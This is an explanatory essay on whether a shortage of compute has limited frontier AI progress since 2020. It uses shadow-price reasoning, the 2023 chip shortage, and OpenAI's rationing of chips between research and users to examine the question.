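# Has a shortage of compute limited frontier AI progress since 2020?

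## What it means for compute to limit AI progress

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), money or chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (released in 2022) that would provide the same processing power. Only a few companies have enough compute to develop the most capable general models of their time. These frontier labs include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

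Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. Supply lags demand because production depends on a chain of companies and can grow only as fast as the slowest of them expands. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the leading chips. Three other companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory inside them, which was perhaps the main bottleneck in late 2025.

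Compute has grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in compute used to train frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total processing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after a surge of roughly 6× in 2023. A dollar spent on chips has also bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. A "shortage of compute" therefore means that labs had less than they would have used, even as their supply grew. Whether it limited progress depends on how much faster models would have improved with more compute. Nobody can observe that directly, so all the evidence is indirect.

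A limit on one lab also differs from a limit on the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A lab can therefore grow faster than chip production by buying chips that would otherwise go to others, though not for long. If two labs together held 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled their stock each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. They would then have little room to keep growing faster than the world's stock.

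### Three uses for the same chips

Labs use compute for research and inference. Research compute includes the final training run, which is the single large computation that produces a released model. Before that run, a lab also uses research compute to run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that it never releases. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or do tasks for them.

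Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small share of spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate was based on press reports of documents that investors had seen, which included projections for the last quarter. Final runs accounted for only 9.6 per cent of the research compute spending, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They found shares of 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they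 probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

Experiments need a lot of compute partly because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", a remark Epoch AI cites in an essay on software progress. A researcher with a promising idea may need thousands of chips to learn whether it works.

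The size of published models can be a misleading sign of a compute shortage, because final training runs can shrink while total compute use grows. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. Yet Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's research budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year.

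Research and inference compete for compute because the same chips can do both. By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between the two, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) base a policy proposal on companies' ability to move chips between uses. In their hypothetical example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and devotes 51 per cent to serving customers. Contracts and locations make some chips harder to reassign. Over a longer period, inference also partly supports research, because companies can use customers' payments to rent research chips the following year.

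### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A constraint binds if relaxing it slightly would make it possible to achieve more. The idea comes from the mathematics of dividing limited resources among competing uses.

A lab might have 100 chips for a month and two projects to use them on. Training a new model can use up to 80 chips, and the lab estimates that each is worth $5,000 there. Testing a new method can use up to 60, at an estimated $3,000 each. The lab therefore gives 80 chips to training and the remaining 20 to testing. A 101st chip would also go to testing and add $3,000 in value. This is the shadow price of a chip, meaning the value to the lab of having one more. *Linear Optimization and Duality* (Tovey, 2020) describes it as what you would be willing to pay for the extra unit.

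The shadow price is the value of the next chip, not the $5,000 that a chip earns in its best use or the average of $4,600. If the lab had 140 chips, both projects would be full, so a 141st would sit idle and be worth nothing. *Linear Programming Notes VI*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the general rule that a constraint with slack has a price of zero, and that a positive price means the constraint binds. The price can also be zero when there is no slack, as with exactly 140 chips, so a fully occupied data centre does not prove that its owner is short of compute.

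If the market rent for a chip is $2,000 a month, the lab with 100 chips gains $1,000 on every extra one it can rent, up to the 140th. If it does not rent them, something other than the rent is stopping it. Perhaps the supplier has none left and is rationing, that is, sharing chips out by queue or decision instead of by price. (The $3,000 here is the value before rent. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that people go wrong on this point: where the calculation has already subtracted a cost, the shadow price is what the buyer can afford on top of that cost.)

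Suppose the lab also needs one engineer for every 10 chips it uses for training and one for every 20 it uses for testing. The plan above needs nine engineers, but the lab has eight. Its best plan is now to use 60 chips for training and 40 for testing, which is worth $420,000. A ninth engineer would add $40,000. One more chip would add $1,000, because the lab could use it for testing and move another chip from training to testing, gaining $6,000 and losing $5,000. So engineers and chips both bind, but the shadow price of a chip has dropped from $3,000 to $1,000. That is below the market rent, and the lab would now turn down more chips at $2,000.

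Compute can limit AI progress at the same time as talent, data and ideas, and how tightly it does so depends on how much of the others a lab has. Development economists met the same problem when they asked what holds poor countries back. Santos and Hani argue in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that nobody can judge one constraint in isolation, because its importance depends on the inputs that go with it. The useful question is which constraint would bring the largest gain if relaxed.

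There are signs that several constraints limit AI progress at once. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and tentatively attributes the improvement to better data. This is evidence that compute isn't the only constraint, but it is weaker than it seems because making and testing better data also takes compute, which a measure of training compute can miss.

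### From cost to compute, and from compute to progress

The argument that more expensive compute would slow AI progress depends on two claims. The first is that if chips cost more, labs will have fewer of them than they otherwise would. The second is that with fewer chips, labs will improve their models more slowly. Almost all the historical evidence bears on the second claim.

If the monthly rent per chip rises by 30 per cent, from $2,000 to $2,600, the effect on the earlier lab with 100 chips and enough engineers depends on what limited it to 100. If the supplier was rationing chips, the lab keeps all 100, because even the least valuable of them is worth $3,000 a month. It pays $60,000 more and does the same work. If the limit was a fixed budget of $200,000 a month, the lab can now afford only 76 chips, so it abandons the tests, trims the model and loses $80,000 of value. Chips are equally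 useful in both cases, so a given number of them produces the same progress, but the higher rent slows the lab only if its budget was the limit.

Evidence that compute drives progress, however strong, does not show how much less compute labs would buy if the price rose. It may even be a reason to expect a small reduction, because the more a lab gains from a chip, the more it will pay before giving the chip up. A severe shortage can therefore make a lab's purchases less sensitive to price. (A higher price could also slow progress separately, by leaving the lab less money for engineers.) Conversely, labs might cut their purchases sharply when prices rise but lose little progress, if the chips they gave up were doing unimportant work.

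Whether money or chips run out first is therefore a separate question. Hutcheson (2026) examined Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Higher prices also do not easily increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI found that four chip designers already used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, by value, in 2025. That left little for them to take from other buyers.

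According to Epoch AI, the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Over a longer period, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that compute spending grew 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, far more than the price rise could account for. So the labs bought more compute even as it became more expensive. Growing demand from these labs probably pushed up both the price and the amount bought, so the pattern does not show that price has no effect. A tax would raise the price without any such growth in demand.

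### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Executives' statements are the most plentiful evidence of a shortage and the easiest to discount. A company that says it cannot get enough chips is also telling investors that customers want more than it can sell. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was raising about $30 billion and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, while investors asked whether revenue could support the companies' enormous compute commitments. Claiming a shortage can also help a company lobby for power and permits or excuse a late product. Every company would like more chips at some price, so a company's statement that it stopped a project for lack of chips is much stronger evidence than a statement that it wants more. Admissions that hurt the speaker's interests, or that carry legal penalties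 if false, deserve more weight.

Usage limits and queues are harder to fake, since a company gains little by turning paying customers away, but they may reflect a shortage only for inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4×. These are rough estimates from imperfect proxies, and even if they are right, a lab could make its users wait in order to protect its research. Some limits would exist even with plentiful chips, because subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for more requests and have no reason to stop. A queue can still be relevant to research, because a lab that can move chips freely will be tempted to take them from its researchers once the queue loses it enough business. Evidence that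 the lab did so would suggest that the shortage reached research too.

Delays bear directly on progress, but a model can be late because a run went badly, safety tests turned something up, or managers changed their plans. The economist Dani Rodrik gives a useful rule in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (2013), a set of slides on diagnosing slow growth: "a constant cannot explain a change". If a lab was short of chips throughout, the shortage cannot by itself explain why one model was late and the next was on time. Something must have changed, such as a cluster opening late. A gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build, so a shortage today may be due more to a cautious forecast two years ago than to any present limit on what money can buy.

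The prices labs pay for chips are better evidence of how much compute limits them than their public statements are. A lab that rents chips well above the usual rate presumably expects them to be worth at least that much, which suggests a lower bound on its shadow price (the value to the lab of one more unit of compute). But the lab's expectation can be wrong, and the price in a long contract may not reflect the current rate. A low price is also weak evidence that compute is plentiful, because a supplier that rations its chips may charge much less than they are worth to the buyer.

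The remaining method, comparing labs that have more compute with labs that have less, resembles an experiment most closely, but the labs also differ in staff, data, strategy and luck. Success can also lead to more compute, since a successful model brings in revenue to rent more chips. A lab that trails can copy methods that the leaders paid to discover, which makes compute look less important than it was to the leaders. Even the ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 put OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, but DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Google owns far more than that and uses much of it for other things. Rodrik suggests a sharper test: comparing activities that depend heavily on the scarce input with those that depend on it little. For AI, that would mean looking inside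 a single lab to see whether projects that need many chips stall while those that need few go ahead.

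## From GPT-3 to the chip shortage of 2023

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described the model and disclosed an uncorrected mistake. They had tried to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in the tests used to grade GPT-3, since a model can memorise answers it has already seen, but a bug in the filter left some in. They wrote that retraining was "not feasible" because of the cost. Instead they estimated how much the overlaps had inflated the scores, found little effect on most tests, and marked or left out the doubtful results.

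The sum was small by later standards. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $2 million in 2023 dollars, counting only energy and the run's share of the hardware cost. Renting the same chips would have cost more. The remark is evidence that price affected how much compute OpenAI used, because with free chips the team would presumably have trained the model again. It is weaker evidence that compute limited progress, because a second run would have given OpenAI cleaner test scores but probably not a much more capable model.

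### A better model from the same compute

A lab that has enough compute for only one large run has to decide beforehand how to divide it between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so doubling the model's size on a fixed budget halves the amount of text it can train on. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to put most of any increase in compute into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Many of the large models that followed trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had.

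At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. Models that were too small or too large for the budget both predicted text worse than those in between. The researchers also fitted a formula to the prediction error, or loss:

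L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. The best split of a fixed compute budget is the one where shifting a little compute between model size and training text no longer reduces the total error. Three methods of estimating this split all found that size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times as large and train on about three times as much text.

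By this rule, the leading models were far too large for the compute used to train them. A model of GPT-3's size needed 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12 times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. It did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks in another collection, BIG-bench. The comparison covered only two large runs, and the team had also changed other details of training, so the new split of compute between model size and data may not account for the whole gain.

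DeepMind's budget did limit Gopher, since more compute would have made it better, but using the same compute differently would have improved it too. A lab can be limited by its budget and still waste much of it, so the improvement it could get from more chips doesn't measure how much it could improve without them. Finding the waste also took compute, though not much per experiment, since the largest of the nine fixed budgets was about half a per cent of Gopher's. A lab with too few chips to run those experiments might have kept building oversized models.

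According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinchilla rule minimises only the training error for a fixed training budget. A lab that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because each answer then costs less to produce. This saving became much more important when ChatGPT attracted a mass audience.

### How the 2023 shortage developed

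OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when Nvidia had too much stock. Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes a supply chain that went from severe shortage to excess during 2022. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2023 was $6.05 billion, 21 per cent less than a year earlier. Nearly all of the drop came from gaming, so the surplus probably consisted mainly of gaming chips rather than AI chips.

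By March 2023 Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, was short of hardware for its own products. Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin of The Information, a technology news outlet, reported, citing three current employees, that Microsoft was rationing access among internal teams building AI tools. It wanted to keep enough capacity for the chatbot in its Bing search engine and a forthcoming set of Office tools, both of which used OpenAI's new GPT-4. At least one customer also described a long wait to use OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The report did not mention any cut in the compute available for training OpenAI's next model.

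The shortage soon reached customers of the other large cloud companies. By April, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all limiting access to AI servers, according to IT Brew (2023), and Slashdot's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google* quotes reports of months-long waits. *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage* attributes part of the problem to Nvidia typically taking months to fill an order and some cloud companies ordering too late. Google, which designs its own AI chips (called TPUs), said it could meet nearly all its customers' demand. In May, Microsoft and Oracle were considering renting servers from each other, according to *Microsoft and Oracle Considering Alliance to Solve GPU Shortage* (Bhardwaj, 2023).

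Nvidia could not quickly make more H100s because TSMC did not have enough packaging capacity. TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, then mounts each one beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held in July, chief executive C. C. Wei told analysts that the company had no problem supplying the wafers for AI but could not meet all the demand for CoWoS. TSMC's wafer factories were less busy than before and had spare capacity. The company expected its total revenue to fall by about 10 per cent that year because nearly every other market was weak, and AI processors brought in only about 6 per cent of revenue.

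Accounts differ on who was to blame. IT Brew cited a report that chipmakers had failed to anticipate the rush into AI. Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, denied that the company had misjudged demand and blamed packaging, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). Both accounts can be true, because TSMC would have built more packaging lines if its customers had asked early enough. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September that demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

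Liu also said that TSMC was meeting about 80 per cent of its customers' needs and would take about a year and a half to catch up, according to Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*. The true shortfall may have been smaller, since buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they want. When an analyst asked in July how TSMC could tell whether aggressive bookings reflected real demand, Liu replied that it could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue into the next year. TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity in 2024 but kept its overall investment for 2023 near the bottom of the planned range.

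Buyers still had to wait for chips despite higher prices. Asked whether TSMC would charge more for CoWoS, Wei said customers cared most about assurance of supply, though he added that TSMC would still "sell our value". Nvidia decided how to divide its chips among buyers, and told investors in February 2024 that it wanted to allocate them fairly and avoid waste, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo found in *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* that Microsoft and other cloud companies were in turn diverting chips to their own teams and largest customers. Startups competed for the rest at higher prices, and even well-funded ones struggled to get servers.

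Money still mattered to some extent. Liu said on the July call that AI chips were displacing ordinary server processors in the short term because the cloud companies' investment budgets were fixed. The companies could shift spending between kinds of chips within a year, but increasing their total budgets took longer.

### What OpenAI said it had to postpone

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met about 20 software developers in London. One of them, Raza Habib, ran a startup called Humanloop and published notes of the meeting on its website. He wrote that OpenAI was extremely short of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia makes, and that this was delaying many of its short-term plans. Humanloop then withdrew the post at OpenAI's request, as Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, reported for Fortune. The text survives in copies such as Readwise's *OpenAI's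 plans according to Sam Altman*. It links these problems and delays to the shortage:

- OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models, was slow and unreliable. This was customers' biggest complaint, and Altman attributed most of it to the shortage.
- OpenAI could not give more customers the version of GPT-4 that handled 32,000 tokens at a time. Most had a version limited to 8,000.
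- It had too few chips to expand fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own data.
- It had to limit its offer of private copies of a model, for which customers committed at least $100,000 in advance.
- It could not let everyone use GPT-4's ability to interpret images until more GPUs arrived. OpenAI had demonstrated this feature in March and now planned a general release for 2024.

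All of these are services for customers. Most are inference, and fine-tuning is small-scale training for a customer. Habib's notes include no example of a research project or new model that OpenAI had delayed for lack of chips. Altman did say that model growth would probably slow to a doubling or tripling in size each year, because the earlier, much faster pace was unsustainable. (Kahn took him to mean that future models would be only two or three times the size of GPT-4.) Habib does not link this slowdown to the chip shortage.

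OpenAI's methods also made the shortage worse. It was not yet using more efficient ways to fine-tune a model, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Its models also compared every token in a text with every other, so the compute needed for those comparisons grew with the square of the text's length. Going from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 multiplied it by 16. As with Gopher, either more chips or better methods would have helped.

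Habib's notes are second-hand, and Altman was speaking to customers who were unhappy with the service, which gave him a reason to blame a shortage outside his control. But the notes are specific about what OpenAI could not release, and the company wanted them taken down, so they are unlikely to have been publicity. They also fit the separate reports of rationing at Microsoft two months earlier. They are good evidence that a lack of chips delayed OpenAI's products in 2023. Evidence about how the shortage affected its researchers comes mostly from later years, when OpenAI's staff described how it rationed chips.

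### When and why the shortage eased

Supply began to improve that autumn. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft Tech Chief Prefers Using NVIDIA AI GPUs* (2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told a conference in late September 2023 that GPUs were still hard to get but that the situation was "getting better every week". On Nvidia's earnings call in February 2024, a UBS analyst said that lead times had come down "quite a bit".

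The main reason was a large increase in supply, and there is no sign that demand had fallen. Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2024 was about five times that of a year earlier. The company's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes the growth to higher shipments of the H100's generation of chips and the networking equipment sold with them. Revenue can overstate growth in the number of chips sold if prices also rise, but Epoch AI estimates that the processing power of AI chips sold rose roughly sixfold in 2023.

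The improvement came sooner than TSMC had forecast, though perhaps not for everyone. Scott was speaking for a large cloud company, and such companies accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Startups may have waited longer. TSMC was also building a $2.9 billion packaging plant, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*, but the plant could hardly have helped by September. The relief was also not permanent, since Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that demand for tokens is outgrowing supply.

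### Whether training slowed down

If the shortage held back the development of models as well as products, the largest training runs might have stopped growing for a time. The effect would probably be clearest in models released in 2024, because labs need time to install chips, train models on them and prepare those models for release. Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest runs are as follows.

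| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Growth in the compute used for the largest training run seems to have paused, mostly in 2024. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, it grew about 4.5× a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2024, but no model released that year has an estimate above Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, which is about a sixth of that. The largest run had partly caught up by July 2025, when Grok 4 reached about three-quarters of the compute that the earlier growth rate implied for that date.

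Epoch AI's published growth rates do not show this pause, but one flat year at the end of a long period would barely change the fitted trend. *Machine Learning Trends* found that training compute grew 4–5× a year from 2010 to May 2024, and the only slowdown Epoch AI identified began around 2018. The estimates for single models are a more serious problem. Epoch AI inferred several of them from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it gives no figure for some models. That error alone could not hide a sixfold gap, but a large run that the developer kept secret could.

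Even if the pause was real, the shortage may not have caused it, because labs were changing their methods at the same time. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He gave four reasons: unexpectedly high demand for inference, the Chinchilla result, the growing use of models that reason at length before they answer, and training on synthetic data. A smaller model doesn't necessarily need a smaller training run, since the lab can train it on more text. But generating synthetic data and reasoning at length use compute outside the final training run.

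Erdil's first reason is partly the shortage itself. When user demand exceeds a lab's supply of chips, the lab gains more from a model that takes less compute to run, so the shortage probably influenced what kind of models labs built. Capabilities kept improving despite the pause in the largest training runs, though they might have improved faster with more chips. Erdil noted that by December 2024, the best models anyone could download, with 70 billion and 123 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined index of tests.

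Early access to chips does not seem to have given any lab a lasting lead in the size of its training runs. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it must have trained the model before the shortage became severe. Google, which had its own TPUs, used 2.4 times as much compute for Gemini 1.0 Ultra nine months later. But by February 2024 the French startup Mistral AI had trained a model with about half of GPT-4's compute, and by August Meta and xAI had each trained one with more than half of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's.

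Some companies with excellent access to chips did not train especially large models. Amazon ran one of the biggest cloud services, but its Titan model of September 2023 used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute. Nvidia, which decided who received its chips, released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, using slightly less compute than GPT-4 had 15 months earlier. Both companies had eager customers for their chips, so they gave up revenue on every chip they kept for their own models.

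## OpenAI: dividing scarce chips between research and users

OpenAI owned very little compute in 2024. It rented chips in Microsoft's data centres, so its rental bills cover nearly all the compute it used that year. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, or about $7 billion in total.

The research figure depends on a guess about accounting. According to press reports, the documents OpenAI gave investors listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute, or $5 billion including training. Spreading the cost over four years would raise that combined figure to $7 billion, and not spreading it would lower the figure to $4 billion. The overall compute total is plausible,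 because OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and reportedly made a large loss. The inference figure leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

To find the share that went to final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it had evidence about the chips used, and its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. A run on 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $350 million, most of the roughly $500 million that Denain and Wu estimate for all the final runs. The lowest values in every range give $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even at $1.2 billion, roughly three-quarters of a $5 billion research budget would have gone to other work.

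### Why a shortage falls mainly on experiments

If OpenAI had lost a fifth of its research compute in 2024, it would have had to cut $1 billion of compute spending. Cancelling every final training run would have saved only half of that. Protecting those runs would have meant cutting the rest of its research compute by about 22 per cent. A general shortage of research compute therefore mostly means fewer or smaller experiments, less synthetic data and fewer trial models.

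Progress might fall by less than 22 per cent, since managers would presumably drop the least promising work first. The loss could also take a long time to appear, because an experiment skipped in 2024 might have improved a model released in 2026. Outsiders would not know that the experiment had been skipped.

A lab with a large annual budget can also have trouble gathering enough chips for a final training run, because the run needs a great many at the same time. At $2 per chip per hour, $5 billion would rent about 285,000 H100s for a year. A four-month run on 60,000 of them would account for only 7 per cent of that spending but tie up about a fifth of the chips while it lasted.

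### How OpenAI rations chips

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in October 2024, someone asked Altman why OpenAI's next models were taking so long. He replied that the models had become complex, that OpenAI could not ship as many things in parallel as it wanted, and that it faced hard decisions about how to divide its compute among many good ideas. This goes further than the account of his 2023 remarks to developers, which mentioned only delayed services.

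In an interview a year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how the company makes these decisions. Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, set the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects. A small team handled the chips, and someone who needed more would ask it to find projects that were winding down. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in late 2025 that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reviewed and ranked about 300 projects every month or two to decide which should get compute.

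OpenAI has certainly rationed its chips, but that is not strong evidence of a severe shortage, because any company with a budget has to turn down some projects. The evidence would be stronger if the best of the rejected projects were worth more than the rent on the chips they needed. The executives' accounts suggest that many of these projects were attractive, but people who are raising money for data centres have good reason to describe them that way.

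### The pledge to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team over the next four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people.

The team broke up in May 2024, when both leaders left. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, its allocation never came close to the promised 20 per cent and managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A person on the team gave TechCrunch a similar account. Most of these sources were anonymous and may have left on bad terms, but Leike made his complaint under his own name.

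The pledge's wording made it hard to enforce. Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the team should have received 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the end. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. The company's compute later grew 9.5-fold (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). If the pledge meant 20 per cent of roughly the 2023 amount, it would have come to about 2 per cent of the larger fleet.

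The refusals suggest that chips were scarce inside OpenAI's research division, since managers would have had little reason to break a public promise if they had spare chips. But they don't show that scarcity slowed the development of more capable models. The chips denied to the Superalignment team presumably went to other teams, some of which were working on capabilities, so a shortage can change which research a lab does as well as how much.

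### GPT-4.5: a late release and a difficult run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, at first only to subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Altman said the company had wanted to release it to $20 Plus subscribers at the same time but was "out of GPUs". TechSpot reported that he expected to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then open the model to Plus subscribers. He called GPT-4.5 "a giant, expensive model", and OpenAI charged developers 15 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output.

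The shortage of chips therefore delayed the model for most paying customers by about a week. It cannot explain why GPT-4.5 was not released until 2025. Epoch AI thinks the training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, five months before OpenAI ran out of chips to serve the model. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) mentions several reports from late 2024 that OpenAI's next model was already behind schedule and costing more than expected.

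Compute did complicate the training. In a discussion that OpenAI recorded in April 2025, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company wanted about ten times as much compute as it had used for GPT-4 and could not find that much in a single cluster. It had to spread the run over several. Chips in one training run constantly exchange results, and connections between clusters are slower than those inside one, so the engineers had to rebuild much of their software. (Epoch AI based its estimate of the number of chips partly on satellite images of one Microsoft site in Arizona. If other sites contributed, the true number may be higher.)

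A larger cluster would have spared OpenAI some of this work, but other problems also slowed the run. Early on, the team's tracker showed an expected finish about two years away, and the date became realistic only after engineers fixed several faults. One bug crashed the run as rarely as once in a thousand steps, which made it easy to ignore and hard to find. Before the run, the team also did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk of failure. The trial runs and debugging took skilled people's time as well as chips. The faults also wasted compute, so fixing them had much the same effect as adding chips.

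One researcher in the discussion said that compute had been the main limit through GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 data had become the tighter limit in some respects. Altman took this to mean that compute no longer limited the best models OpenAI could produce. He had good reason to emphasise a shortage, so his statement deserves some weight. But it was about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI was by then moving its effort to a later stage.

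### GPT-5: scarcity or a better use of chips?

In February 2025 Altman said GPT-5 was "weeks/months" away. In April he postponed it by a few months and gave three reasons: OpenAI had found that it could make the model much better than planned, combining the parts was harder than expected, and the company wanted enough capacity for the demand it foresaw. Only the last reason is about chips, and it concerns serving users. GPT-5 came out in August.

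GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training, in which developers teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions and solve problems. Until late 2024, labs typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training far more productive.

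Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million and, with the new methods, improve performance at least as much. By the same estimate, a lab could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million and get the same performance. These numbers are rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies from test to test. But even if they are off by several times, OpenAI would have been wrong to put its next chips into more pre-training.

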